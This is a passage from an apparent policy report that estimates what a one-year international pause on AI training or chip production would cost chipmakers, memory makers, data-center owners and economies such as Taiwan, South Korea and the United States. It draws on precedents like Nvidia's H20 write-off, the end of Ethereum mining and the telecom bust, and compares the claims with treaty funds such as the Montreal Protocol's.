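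These losses add up to $15 billion, but that total counts some of the money twice, because Nvidia had bought the stock to fill the orders. If the stock it wrote off would have filled exactly the $10.5 billion of lost orders, Nvidia lost $10.5 billion, made up of $6 billion in profit and $4.5 billion spent on chips and parts it couldn't sell. With enough warning to avoid buying them, it would have lost only the $6 billion. Announcing a pause's start date several months ahead could therefore considerably reduce the claims. AllMind's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* records Nvidia's complaint that the new rule gave it no grace period to sell the stock it had.

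On the same call, Nvidia told investors that the H20 had no market outside China. But in the next quarter it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the earlier charge. Nvidia had also warned of a $5.5 billion charge, but the actual charge was $1 billion lower because it could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia probably believed what it said in each case, but a fund should wait a few months before accepting that a seller's inventory is worthless.

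Most of the Chinese orders did not return, even after the US government agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20 again in exchange for a share of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October. A global pause would hurt Nvidia less in this respect, because it would also stop Huawei, so customers could not spend the year switching to a rival.

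Nvidia's shareholders bore the loss from the export ban, and the government paid them nothing. The ban did them little harm because customers in other countries wanted all the accelerators Nvidia could make. A year later, the company reported an 85% rise in quarterly revenue. Under a global compute cap or production halt, Nvidia could not make up lost sales in other countries, so the ban is a poor guide to the total loss.

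The H20 case is better evidence about losses on stock. Nvidia's charge equaled about 63% of the H20 sales it would have made in a full quarter, counting both the chips it shipped and those it couldn't. The same share of its data-center sales in the October 2026 quarter would be about $68 billion, far more than the $16 billion it would lose if half of its July inventory became worthless. The H20 comparison probably overstates the loss from a one-year pause, because Nvidia could keep most of its parts and use them afterward. But it suggests that commitments to buy from suppliers could cost Nvidia more than the stock it already holds.

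### The end of Ethereum mining

Until September 15, 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people to run calculations that secured its network. These "miners" mostly used graphics processors, the chips Nvidia and AMD sell to gamers. That day Ethereum switched to a system in which people secure the network by depositing their own coins. Mining ended at once, and the network's electricity use fell by more than 99%.

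For owners of the machines, the end of Ethereum mining was much like a permanent ban on training. They kept their chips and could use them for anything except what they had bought them for. Many switched to mining smaller currencies. Those currencies paid out a fixed number of coins each day, however many machines were mining, and together they paid well under a tenth of what Ethereum had. If every miner had switched, the average machine would have earned less than a tenth of its old income, often too little to cover its electricity. Many owners turned their machines off.

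AI chips have a much larger second use. If frontier developers stopped all their research, they would free about 19% of the world's AI computing, and everyone else would have to absorb 23% more capacity than they use now. Even if those customers spent no more in total, the average income per chip would fall by only 19%. The small size of the remaining market ruined the miners, and AI data-center owners would not face that problem in a training-only pause.

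Resale prices had fallen well before the switch. By the summer of 2022, popular used graphics cards cost roughly half as much as in January. Cryptocurrency prices had crashed in the spring, the pandemic chip shortage was easing, and Ethereum's developers had been promising the switch for years. Compensating miners for the fall in resale prices on the day of the switch would have paid them very little, while measuring the fall from January would have also compensated them for the crash and the end of the shortage.

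Gamers bought many of the used cards. Some miners, including the Canadian company Hive, rented out their better chips for AI and other computing. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that began as an Ethereum miner, could still use its experience of running thousands of processors. But it built its new business mainly by buying data-center chips, because most gaming cards have too little memory for large AI models.

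The effect on chip sales is harder to measure. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell from $3.6 billion in the quarter to April 2022 to $2.0 billion and then $1.6 billion in the next two quarters. It also took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for excess stock, though some of that was for data centers. Used cards competed with Nvidia's new ones, and chips freed from training might likewise compete with new chips in a pause.

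Nvidia said it could not accurately measure how much of the drop came from mining. Earlier that year it had paid $5.5 million to settle a regulator's charge that it had failed to tell investors how much miners were adding to its sales in 2017. A company that sells chips through shops and distributors often doesn't know what buyers do with them. Nvidia knows its largest AI customers much better, but it would still have to show which orders were for training.

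### The telecom bust

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable and buy the equipment that sends data through it, expecting internet traffic to grow faster than it did. When investors stopped lending, equipment orders collapsed. Sales at Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment, fell 30% in one quarter in early 2001, from about $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion, and the company wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory.

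Cisco had ordered many of the parts in that stock far ahead because they were scarce, as Nvidia is doing now. The write-off equaled a third of the previous quarter's sales. At that rate Nvidia would write off about $39 billion, less than the H20 comparison implies but still more than its July inventory. Cisco later used or sold several hundred million dollars' worth of the written-off parts, so its first estimate, like Nvidia's, was somewhat too high.

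Cisco's annual sales did not pass their 2001 level until 2005, because its customers were short of money and already had too much equipment. A pause with a known end date wouldn't by itself create either problem, and a compute cap would leave customers with less equipment than they had planned to own. But investors could lose confidence during the year and not come back when the pause ends. Parekh puts peak investment at 1.1% of American economic output for the internet and telecom boom and 3.6% for AI, so a similar loss of confidence now would hit a boom more than three times as large relative to the economy.

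Owners of the fiber did worse than Cisco. Soon after the crash, they were using only a few percent of the fiber in the ground. New equipment could send many streams of data down one strand, each on its own color of light, so companies needed far fewer strands than they had expected. Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million.

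The cable still worked, and over the next two decades it carried video streaming and cloud computing. Google began buying idle fiber in the mid-2000s. Shareholders and lenders had lost most of their money, while later owners and internet users got a network at a fraction of what it had cost to build. Compensating the original owners for their full loss would have ignored that gain. A fund would do the same if it paid memory makers for lower prices without counting the savings to memory buyers.

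Fiber lasts for decades, but an AI chip left idle for ten years would be nearly worthless. Kumar (2025) argues in *AI helped save the chip industry* that the expensive features of AI processors also have few other uses. Buildings and grid connections are more like fiber.

### Nvidia's worst day in January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to train. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of about $590 billion and then the largest one-day drop in any company's market value.

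That Monday was also the first day of Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year, in which its sales rose by about 65%. Its gross profit on data-center products that year was about $145 billion, calculated in the same way as its losses in a pause. If every data-center customer had stopped buying for that whole year, Nvidia would therefore have lost gross profit equal to about a quarter of the value its shares lost that Monday. Kumar notes that by July 2025 the shares had recovered and Nvidia had become the first company worth over $4 trillion.

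Investors may have reacted reasonably, since there was a real chance that cheaper training would reduce demand for many years. It turned out not to, so a fund that paid Nvidia $590 billion in February would have compensated the company for a loss that did not occur.

### The fall of November 2026

A larger fall followed the American midterm elections on November 3, 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters in many places rejected data centers. The table shows the S&P 500 index, which covers 500 large American companies, and the Nasdaq index, which contains more technology companies.

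| Date in 2026 | Event | Move in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Record high | S&P 500 companies worth about $70 trillion |
| October 23 | Worries about AI spending | Nasdaq falls 2.6% |
| October 30 | The same worries, for a second day | Nasdaq falls more than 3.5% |
| November 4 | First day after the election | Nasdaq rises 1.4%, but chipmakers fall |
| November 5 | Fears of limits on data centers | Nasdaq falls 5.5% |
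| November 11 | Rebound | S&P 500 is 2.6% below its record |
| November 20 | End of a week of heavy selling | S&P 500 is more than 11% below its record |
| November 23 | Nvidia brings back its chief executive | S&P 500 rises about 5% |
| December 1 | Recovery continues | S&P 500 is 5.3% below its record |

The October figures come from The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) and Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). The Daily News' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026) reports the rebound on November 11, and The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reports the later rebound.

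People often describe the fall on November 5 as a $3 trillion loss. That figure appears in Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026), which used midday prices. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* puts the loss at $2.5 trillion, and NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) puts it at more than $2 trillion. These sources agree about the day's events, but their figures differ by up to $1 trillion, which is more than three times what Nvidia would earn from data centers in a year of flat sales.

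### Fear of regulation or doubt about returns

Oreskovic attributes the November 5 fall to the election. Texas, where several of the largest companies are building data centers, had just elected a governor who campaigned for a temporary ban on new ones. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that companies would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States, and that up to 20% could take much longer to get approved. He also expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029.

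The losses fit this explanation, since limits on new data centers would hurt equipment sellers most. KSL reports that an index of chipmakers fell by 12.3%, while Oreskovic reports that Meta fell by 3.4% and Microsoft by 2.8% during the day. On November 4, shares in Amazon, Meta and Google had risen because investors thought restrictions would leave these companies with more cash, but investors changed their minds a day later.

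MacCarthy and Klaus call the election story a rewriting of history. They point out that AI shares had been falling for weeks, as investors began to doubt that AI would earn enough to justify companies' spending on it. Gartner published its warning about write-downs on October 14, and CoreWeave's shares fell 17% soon afterward. Two weeks before the vote, Parekh wrote that companies worldwide had issued $23 billion of debt for AI in September, down from $113 billion in June.

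Both explanations seem partly right, for different days. The election best explains the fall on November 5, since little else important had changed since the day before. But by November 11 the S&P 500 had recovered most of that week's fall, although the new Congress and the new governor of Texas were still due to take office. The deeper fall came in the week of November 16. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, connects it with high interest rates, Anthropic's stock market listing and Nvidia's troubles. Interest rates can't explain the fall on November 5, because government bond yields fell that day too.

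If fear of regulation caused the fall, it gives a compensation fund a rough idea of how investors would react to a treaty. If doubt about returns caused it, AI companies were already worth less than they had been in October, and the fund should use the lower values as its baseline. Nobody can confidently divide the $2.5 trillion between the two causes, and claimants would have a strong incentive to blame the government for all of it.

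### Why slower building might help developers

MacCarthy and Klaus go further and argue that fewer new data centers could be good for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on training because each fears losing customers if the other gets ahead. Neither can stop alone without being worse off, even though both might benefit from stopping together. A shortage of computing capacity makes training more expensive and a rival less likely to pull ahead, so both companies can spend less on training and use more of their chips to serve customers. MacCarthy and Klaus also think existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business.

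A training pause would have the same effect more directly, because no developer could keep training without breaking the treaty. In an invented example, two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training. A developer that stopped alone would save that $10 billion but lose $15 billion of income to its rival, so it might claim a net loss of $5 billion from the pause. But in a pause the rival stops too, no customers leave, and each developer saves the $10 billion. If they only postpone their training by a year, each still gains about $1 billion at a 10% discount rate. A fund should therefore never accept a developer's loss calculated as if its competitors had carried on training.

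The argument applies only to the extent that new models take customers from existing ones, and some also bring in new business. MacCarthy and Klaus admit that concentrating on inference may not work as a business strategy either. Goldman Sachs, for example, has barred employees who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools, partly because of the cost. Chipmakers would gain nothing from a truce between developers, because many of their sales come from developers racing each other.

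### Why share prices are a poor measure of a claim

A share gives its owner a part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. If investors expect profits to grow at a steady rate g and want a yearly return of r, a standard approximation is

**Value of the company = next year's profit ÷ (r − g)**

Take a company that will earn $100 billion next year, with r at 10% and g at 5%.

| Change | Value of the company | Fall |
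|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 billion | none |
| It loses all of next year's profit and nothing else | $1,909 billion | 4.5% |
| Investors want a return of 11% | $1,667 billion | 17% |
| Investors expect growth of 4% | $1,667 billion | 17% |

A small change in interest rates or in expectations about the distant future can reduce a company's value by more than three times as much as losing a year's profit would. A one-year pause would mostly cause the loss of a year's profit, though it could also delay some later profits.

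Nvidia's shares in the autumn of 2026 are an extreme example of market value moving separately from sales. They nearly halved from their October record, and the company lost close to $3 trillion in value. That is about nine times the $322 billion in sales it would lose if its data-center business stopped for a year, at the latest quarter's rate. Over the same weeks, Nvidia reported that its sales had doubled. On November 23, it regained nearly $1 trillion in value, without any customer having to order more chips, when its co-founder Jensen Huang returned as chief executive eleven days after resigning over a personal scandal (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*).

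*'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that S&P 500 companies lost about $8 trillion between October 6 and November 20 and regained $3 trillion on the next trading day. A fund that valued claims on November 20 would have paid far more than one that waited until the next trading day.

Lawyers sometimes estimate damages from how far a share price moved when unexpected news came out. This works best when one piece of news arrives as a complete surprise. News of a pause would leak out gradually, and each rumor would change the odds that investors gave it. Nobody observes those odds directly, and the estimate depends on them. If shares fell by 5%, the full effect of the pause would be a 25% fall if investors had raised their odds from 10% to 30%, but only a 10% fall if they had raised them from 10% to 60%.

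Investors might also doubt the end date. Once a treaty had stopped training for twelve months, shareholders would know that governments can do so, and could reasonably fear an extension or a second pause. The value of their shares would then fall by much more than a year's profit, even if training resumed on schedule. A fund set up for a one-year pause should cover the losses from that year, but not the fall in share prices caused by fear of a longer pause. Compensation for a longer pause should be settled if governments ever agree to one.

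## A combined estimate for a one-year pause

A one-year pause with a compute cap would cost chipmakers, their suppliers, data-center owners and AI developers roughly $420 billion to $1.05 trillion in lost profits and asset value. A production halt would cost slightly more. A training-only pause could cost up to $320 billion, but the industry as a whole could also have a net loss near zero. These totals are this report's own calculations, not published estimates.

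### The total by scope

Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a minus sign means a gain.

| | Training-only: low | Training-only: high | Compute cap: low | Compute cap: high | Production halt: low | Production halt: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designers and foundries | 0 | 205 | 354 | 640 | 393 | 682 |
| Memory makers | 0 | 18 | 14 | 88 | 15 | 92 |
| Toolmakers | 0 | 41 | 32 | 110 | 32 | 129 |
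| Data centers in use | 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Data centers that open late | 0 | 0 | 26 | 170 | 26 | 170 |
| Developers' net position | −9 | 20 | −9 | 20 | −9 | 20 |
| **Total** | **−8** | **324** | **417** | **1,048** | **457** | **1,123** |

The accelerator estimates in the low columns assume that sales would have stayed flat without a pause, and those in the high columns use Nvidia's own growth forecast. For a training-only pause, the low estimate also assumes that other customers buy every chip that developers no longer want, while the high estimate assumes that 30% of orders are lost.

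Nvidia's rivals lose a tenth as much as Nvidia in the low columns and a fifth as much in the high ones. Both fractions are guesses, but they are below the ceiling of about a third implied by the rivals' share of computing power. The toolmakers' row is four times ASML's loss, making it one of the roughest estimates in the table.

The row for data centers in use starts from an estimate of the world's AI capacity. About 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they used as much power per chip as OpenAI's did, they drew about 17 gigawatts. The calculation assumes that this doubled during 2026, to 35 gigawatts, and that each gigawatt earns $12 billion a year, like the half-depreciated campus, for a total rent of $420 billion a year. Research at the five leading developers uses about 19% of the capacity, which rents for $80 billion a year. If all of that research stopped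 and inference customers rented the chips at half the old price, owners would lose $40 billion.

Under a compute cap with strong demand, compute owners would gain more than $70 billion from higher rents. The table shows this gain as zero because their customers would pay that money. It also leaves out the fall in ordinary memory prices because that would help buyers as much as it hurt sellers.

For late openings, the high columns show the $195 billion cost of delaying all 36 gigawatts under construction in the United States by a year, less $25 billion on the assumption that a fifth of the sites would have opened six months late anyway. The low columns are based on half the capacity opening three months late, with a similar deduction. Both estimates leave out sites in other countries but include some American sites that are not for AI, so these errors partly cancel out.

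Developers could gain from a pause if they do research mainly to keep up with each other. The five leading developers spend perhaps $100 billion a year on research computing, and postponing all of it by a year would save them about $9 billion. The high columns assume instead that the research is worth 20% more than it costs and that developers never make up the lost year.

None of the rows includes capex. If a claimant added the roughly $730 billion that the four biggest spenders planned for 2026, the low total for a compute cap would rise above $1.1 trillion, although actual losses would be no higher.

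### One cell in full

The $354 billion for accelerator designers and foundries, in the low column for a compute cap, comes from these steps:

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-center sales for a year at the latest quarter's rate | 430 |
| Subtract chips sold as replacements, a tenth of the total | −43 |
| Lost sales | 387 |
| **Nvidia's lost profit, at a gross margin of 74.8%** | **290** |
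| **Rivals' lost profit, at a tenth of Nvidia's** | **29** |
| **Foundry's lost profit on Nvidia's chips** | **35** |
| **Total of the three losses** | **354** |

TSMC would lose $39 billion in a complete stop. Replacement chips would preserve a tenth of the work, which leaves a foundry loss of $35 billion.

### Why the high totals are unlikely

The high totals combine assumptions that don't fit together well. One is that inference customers would pay little for chips freed from research, and another is that sites opening late would have earned the generous rents in the Carnegie model. If demand were that weak, the delayed sites would lose much less than $170 billion.

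The sellers' rows also treat delayed chip orders as permanently lost in both columns. A data center that opens a year late still needs chips, so its owner will order them once the pause ends. A fund that counted the building as delayed but the chip order as lost would be making inconsistent assumptions. If factories could make up 40% of the missing sales over the following two years, the low total for a compute cap would fall from $417 billion to $278 billion.

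### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from that $417 billion and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Total, in billions of dollars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training-only pause to production halt | −8 to 457 | 465 |
| Baseline growth | Accelerator sales halve, or grow as Nvidia forecasts | 220 to 654 | 434 |
| Legal standard | No compensation, or full lost profits | 0 to 417 | 417 |
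| Postponed orders | All return a year late, or none return | 53 to 417 | 364 |
| Freed research chips | Customers rent all of them, or none | 417 to 490 | 73 |
| Life of a chip | Three years, or six | 398 to 453 | 55 |

The first three are close enough that their order could easily change. If the range for baseline growth extended up to the recent industry trend, baseline growth would move the total by $559 billion and rank first. Negotiators can choose the scope and the legal standard. They can't know what sales would have been without a pause, but they could write a baseline into the treaty before any claims arise.

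A chip's lifespan matters less than the debate over depreciation suggests. Under a compute cap, it mainly determines how many replacements Nvidia can sell, and Nvidia loses most of its sales whether chips last three years or six. During a pause in 2027, owners would replace the chips they bought in 2024 if chips last three years, or those they bought in 2021 if chips last six. With purchases growing 2.6-fold a year, the 2024 batch was only 15% as large as the 2026 batch, and the 2021 batch was less than 1% as large.

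Inspections could affect the estimate more than either of the last two inputs. Owners would lose about $96 billion if inspectors kept every AI data center switched off for the first three months, and about $10 billion if they kept only a tenth of the capacity off for that long.

### The total under incremental cost

A fund that paid only incremental costs would owe far less.

| Cost, in billions of dollars | Training-only | Compute cap | Production halt |
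|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to inspected sites | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Converting HBM lines | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Keeping idle foundry capacity ready | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Maintaining unfinished data centers | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **5** | **30** | **32** |

These costs are even less certain than the lost profits. The first row assumes that a tenth of the world's AI chips have to move, and that moving them costs 5% of their purchase price. The second and fourth rows use the conversion and upkeep costs from the earlier invented examples. The foundry estimate uses TSMC's accounts for 2025, when its profit was 45% of its revenue, according to AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?*. After the savings from standing idle, the foundry would still have costs equal to about a fifth of its lost revenue.

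Even if the true costs were three times as high, the total for a compute cap would be less than a quarter of the low estimate of lost profits. The total could also be lower than the table shows, because a fund might count what memory makers earn from ordinary memory as savings and subtract it.

### Taiwan

National accounts provide a check that doesn't rely on company reports. Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, and by 6.51% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). An independent forecast for 2026 is slightly lower, at 12.34%, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). The economy had already grown by 8.76% in 2025, according to Cedar News' *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand*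 (2026).

Taiwan's economy grew 4.27% in 2024. If it had kept growing at that rate for two more years, its output in 2026 would be about 12% smaller than it is now. AmCham Taiwan puts income per head at $38,000 to $40,000, which implies an economy of about $900 billion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026. The boom is therefore worth around $120 billion a year. This is a rough measure of AI's contribution, because AI was already adding to growth in 2024 and some of the later growth had other causes.

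The combined table implies a loss of $35 billion to $59 billion for Taiwan under a compute cap, all of it at TSMC. That is probably too low even for TSMC, whose AI and high-performance computing business made up 55% of its sales in 2025, or about $67 billion. The table includes only $58 billion a year of Nvidia's orders.

Most of the gap must come from the rest of Taiwan's hardware industry. Storey, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's AI servers. Companies such as Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta build the servers, while Delta Electronics makes power and cooling equipment. These companies have much thinner margins than Nvidia, but they employ many people and buy from many local suppliers.

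Measuring Taiwan's loss by its exports would badly overstate it, because Taiwanese companies import many of the parts that go into the servers they export. Exports should reach $938.6 billion in 2026, up from $640 billion in 2025, an increase about two and a half times as large as the growth of the whole economy. About 80% of exports are AI-related hardware, according to Storey, so a claim based on exports could come to $750 billion, equal to three quarters of Taiwan's GDP.

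### South Korea

South Korea's growth rate greatly understates how much its economy depends on AI. The Bank of Korea expects growth of 3.9% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. But *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country's chipmakers will earn nearly 700 trillion won (about $520 billion) in operating profit this year. That is more than a fifth of national income.

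The difference comes from prices. Real GDP measures how much a country produces, so it hardly changes when the same memory chip sells for three times as much, whereas shares of nominal GDP include the higher prices. Electronics, including chips, rose from an average of 7.5% of nominal GDP in 2022–2025 to 20.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*. Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026) reports that exports in October were 93.7% higher than a year earlier. This year's export total has passed $1 trillion for the first time, according to 구 (2026), in *한은, 수출 1조달러 달성에 올해 성장률 3.9%·내년 4.1%로 대폭 상향*.

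The Bank of Korea has also modeled a scenario fairly close to an AI slowdown, in which delayed AI investment, weaker financial markets and more Chinese memory production coincide. 홍 (2026) reports in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* that the scenario lowers growth from 4.1% to 3.4% in 2027 and from 3.0% to 2.1% in 2028. Memory prices are 15% below the main forecast in the first year and 51% below it in the second.

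Korea's economy is worth about $2.5 trillion, so the central bank's figure of 0.7 percentage points of growth is about $18 billion. If Samsung and SK Hynix make about three quarters of the world's HBM, the combined table implies a Korean loss of $11 billion to $66 billion under a compute cap. The central bank's figure is within that range, but its scenario is not a pause and includes a Chinese expansion that a pause would not cause.

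The fall in income would be much larger than the fall in output. Samsung and SK Hynix currently sell memory at a rate of about $730 billion a year, so a 15% fall in prices would cost them $110 billion, and a 51% fall would cost them more than $370 billion. That loss would reduce the South Korean government's tax revenue, so it would have good reason to ask for compensation based on income instead of growth. Other governments would point out that most of the loss comes from cheaper ordinary memory, which buyers outside Korea would welcome.

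### The United States

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts U.S. growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%. AI's share of American growth depends largely on how economists treat imports, because investment in servers adds to GDP but economists have to subtract imported servers.

Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, shows how much the definition matters for the year to the second quarter:

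| What counts as AI investment | Share of US growth |
|---|---|
| All information equipment, software and data-center construction | 50% |
| Computers and software only | 44% |
| Computers, software and data centers, minus net imports of computers and chips | 36% |

Knightley prefers the last measure but thinks it is slightly too high because it includes some ordinary office computers and software, and so settles on about a third. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve method that gives a similar answer. It adds up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computer equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by this method, AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports.

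Other estimates vary much more. Gizmodo cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that investment in information equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, but also a Goldman Sachs economist's view that AI investment contributed "basically zero" in 2025. Furman's figure does not subtract imports, which helps explain the difference.

The third quarter of 2026 was closer to Goldman's view. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports were about equal, so they nearly canceled out. Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites one Russian firm's estimate that imports of AI equipment reduced US GDP growth by 1.5 percentage points. Some of those imports were power equipment that buyers rushed to get before a new tariff in December,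 so a single quarter is a poor baseline.

The combined table implies an American loss of about $350 billion to $830 billion under a compute cap, or 1.1% to 2.5% of GDP. A year of AI growth at the first quarter's pace would add about $240 billion. That figure is of the same order, but it covers only one year's increase in AI investment, whereas a compute cap would also reverse much of the increase from earlier years.

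Subtracting imports can also leave out Nvidia's profit. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a Taiwanese server maker for $30,000, and an American company imports the finished server. The server's price includes Nvidia's profit, which is American income. If economists subtract the whole import but miss Nvidia's sale in Taiwan, they count that profit as foreign. A US government that relied on GDP net of imports could therefore underestimate how much tax revenue it would lose under a compute cap.

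Data on company profits avoid this problem. American corporate profits rose by an annualized $590 billion over the second and third quarters, according to BEA. Nvidia's gross profit rose by about $100 billion, also annualized, over roughly the same period, which equals about a sixth of that increase. One company could hardly contribute that much if AI were adding almost nothing to national income.

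### The three countries compared

| Country | Implied loss under a compute cap | Share of GDP | National-accounts figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $35–59 billion | 3.5–6% | $120 billion of output from the boom |
| South Korea | $11–66 billion | 0.4–2.6% | $18 billion of output lost in the central bank's scenario |
| United States | $350–830 billion | 1.1–2.5% | $240 billion of growth a year from AI investment |

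The United States would lose the most money, but Taiwan would lose the largest share of its economy. The table probably understates Taiwan's loss the most, since the $120 billion is two to three times what the company figures imply.

The company losses are before tax, so they already include lost tax revenue. At an assumed rate of 20% on profits, Taiwan's government would lose $7 billion to $12 billion and South Korea's $2 billion to $13 billion. At the same rate, the 700 trillion won that Korean chipmakers will earn this year would bring in about $104 billion, so the Korean treasury depends much more on ordinary memory than on HBM.

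### What company profits leave out

The money a company saves on wages and parts reduces its claim, but its workers and suppliers lose that income. GDP includes their wages and profits as well as the company's profits.

In Taiwan, the boom has spread beyond exporters. The statistics agency expects consumer spending to grow by 4.74% this year, helped by wages and dividends, and private investment to grow by 14.9% as suppliers expand. A pause would put some of that growth at risk.

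South Korean households have gained less from the boom so far, so they also have less to lose from a one-year interruption. Lee reports that consumer spending fell by 0.2% in the third quarter while the economy grew by 1%. The central bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, expects chip profits to flow back into the economy through taxes, dividends and investment.

In the United States, the lost wages depend on what companies stop buying. Econbrowser points out that cutting imports may do little for domestic producers, who make few substitutes, and that computer purchases may have similarly weak effects. But much of the money spent building data centers and power stations goes to American workers, so a compute cap that let builders finish their sites would protect many of the jobs, even if the buildings then stood empty for a few months.

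Falling share prices could reduce spending too. Knightley estimates that since ChatGPT's release, American households have spent an extra 1.5 cents for each dollar their wealth has grown, or about $500 billion in total. That averages $144 billion a year. At that rate, a lasting $8 trillion fall in share prices, like the one in autumn 2026, would cut spending by about $35 billion a year. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites a higher estimate, that rising wealth accounted for about half of American consumption growth in 2025, or about two thirds of a percentage point of GDP growth.

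A fund could not sensibly compensate shops for sales lost because customers felt poorer. Those lost sales would still affect government budgets, and governments might include that effect in the amount they demand before signing.

### Why some of this loss would be temporary

Workers and materials can move to other jobs, and in the United States other industries have been short of both. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers, and adds that construction of business buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes a 3.3% fall in housing investment to competition from data centers, although Knightley blames high mortgage rates and house prices. An electrician who leaves a data-center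 site could start work on an apartment building within weeks if a developer has one ready to build. In that case, the fund should cover the wages lost in those weeks rather than a full year's wages.

Computer prices, which Baker reports were rising at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, would probably fall as well. Ordinary companies that had put off buying computers could then buy them during a pause, and their purchases would make up for some of the lost AI investment.

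Taiwan would find it harder to adjust. Storey reports that Taiwan's exports other than chips and AI servers have fallen by 40% since 2022. Older manufacturers have struggled to match technology companies' wages, so they might welcome some of the workers laid off during a pause. But they face strong Chinese competition, and former server assembly workers might have to accept lower pay. For a pause of only one year, Taiwanese companies would do better to keep their trained staff. Many of the lost wages would then become company losses that a fund could measure.

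If a fund in either country settled all claims on the day training resumed, it could miss much of the damage to suppliers and overpay Nvidia for orders that were about to return. In the Bank of Korea's scenario, the slowdown takes 0.7 percentage points off growth in the first year and 0.9 points in the second, so the economy is furthest below its forecast path after a one-year pause would have ended. Toolmakers would see a similar delay.

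## How the claims compare with the money in treaty funds

The low estimate for a pause with a compute cap is $417 billion, while the largest treaty fund now operating raises about $2.4 billion a year. Governments have never paid for losses close to this scale through a treaty, but they have paid chemical makers to close factories, settled war claims against Iraq, and bought fuel for North Korea while it kept its reactors shut. How they raised that money and which claims they refused may be more useful to negotiators than the totals.

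### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed costs under the Montreal Protocol, gets a new budget every three years. An expert panel estimates what those countries need, and then governments negotiate. The budgets listed by the Multilateral Fund rise from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026 and add up to $6.2 billion. In 2026 prices that is about $9.6 billion, or $270 million a year. (This and the other price conversions below use US consumer prices and are approximate.)

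The $6.2 billion includes some money twice, because governments carry unspent money from one budget into the next. Only $474 million of the $573 million for 2003–2005 was new, according to CSRwire's *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%*. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that $335 million of this is carryover, so new contributions are only $120 million a year.

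The expert panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the final amount adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short. Slow spending probably made it easier for donors to refuse to give more. In 2025 the Multilateral Fund approved 286 projects worth $138 million, less than half of one year's share of its budget. By June 2026 it had allocated $4.5 billion in total, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

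Some donors have paid late or not at all. A 1996 UNEP status note lists 22% of the contributions agreed for 1991–1996 as unpaid. More than half of the unpaid amount was for 1996, and the Fund expected to receive most of that. But it expected to collect only $1.4 million of the $65 million overdue from earlier years.

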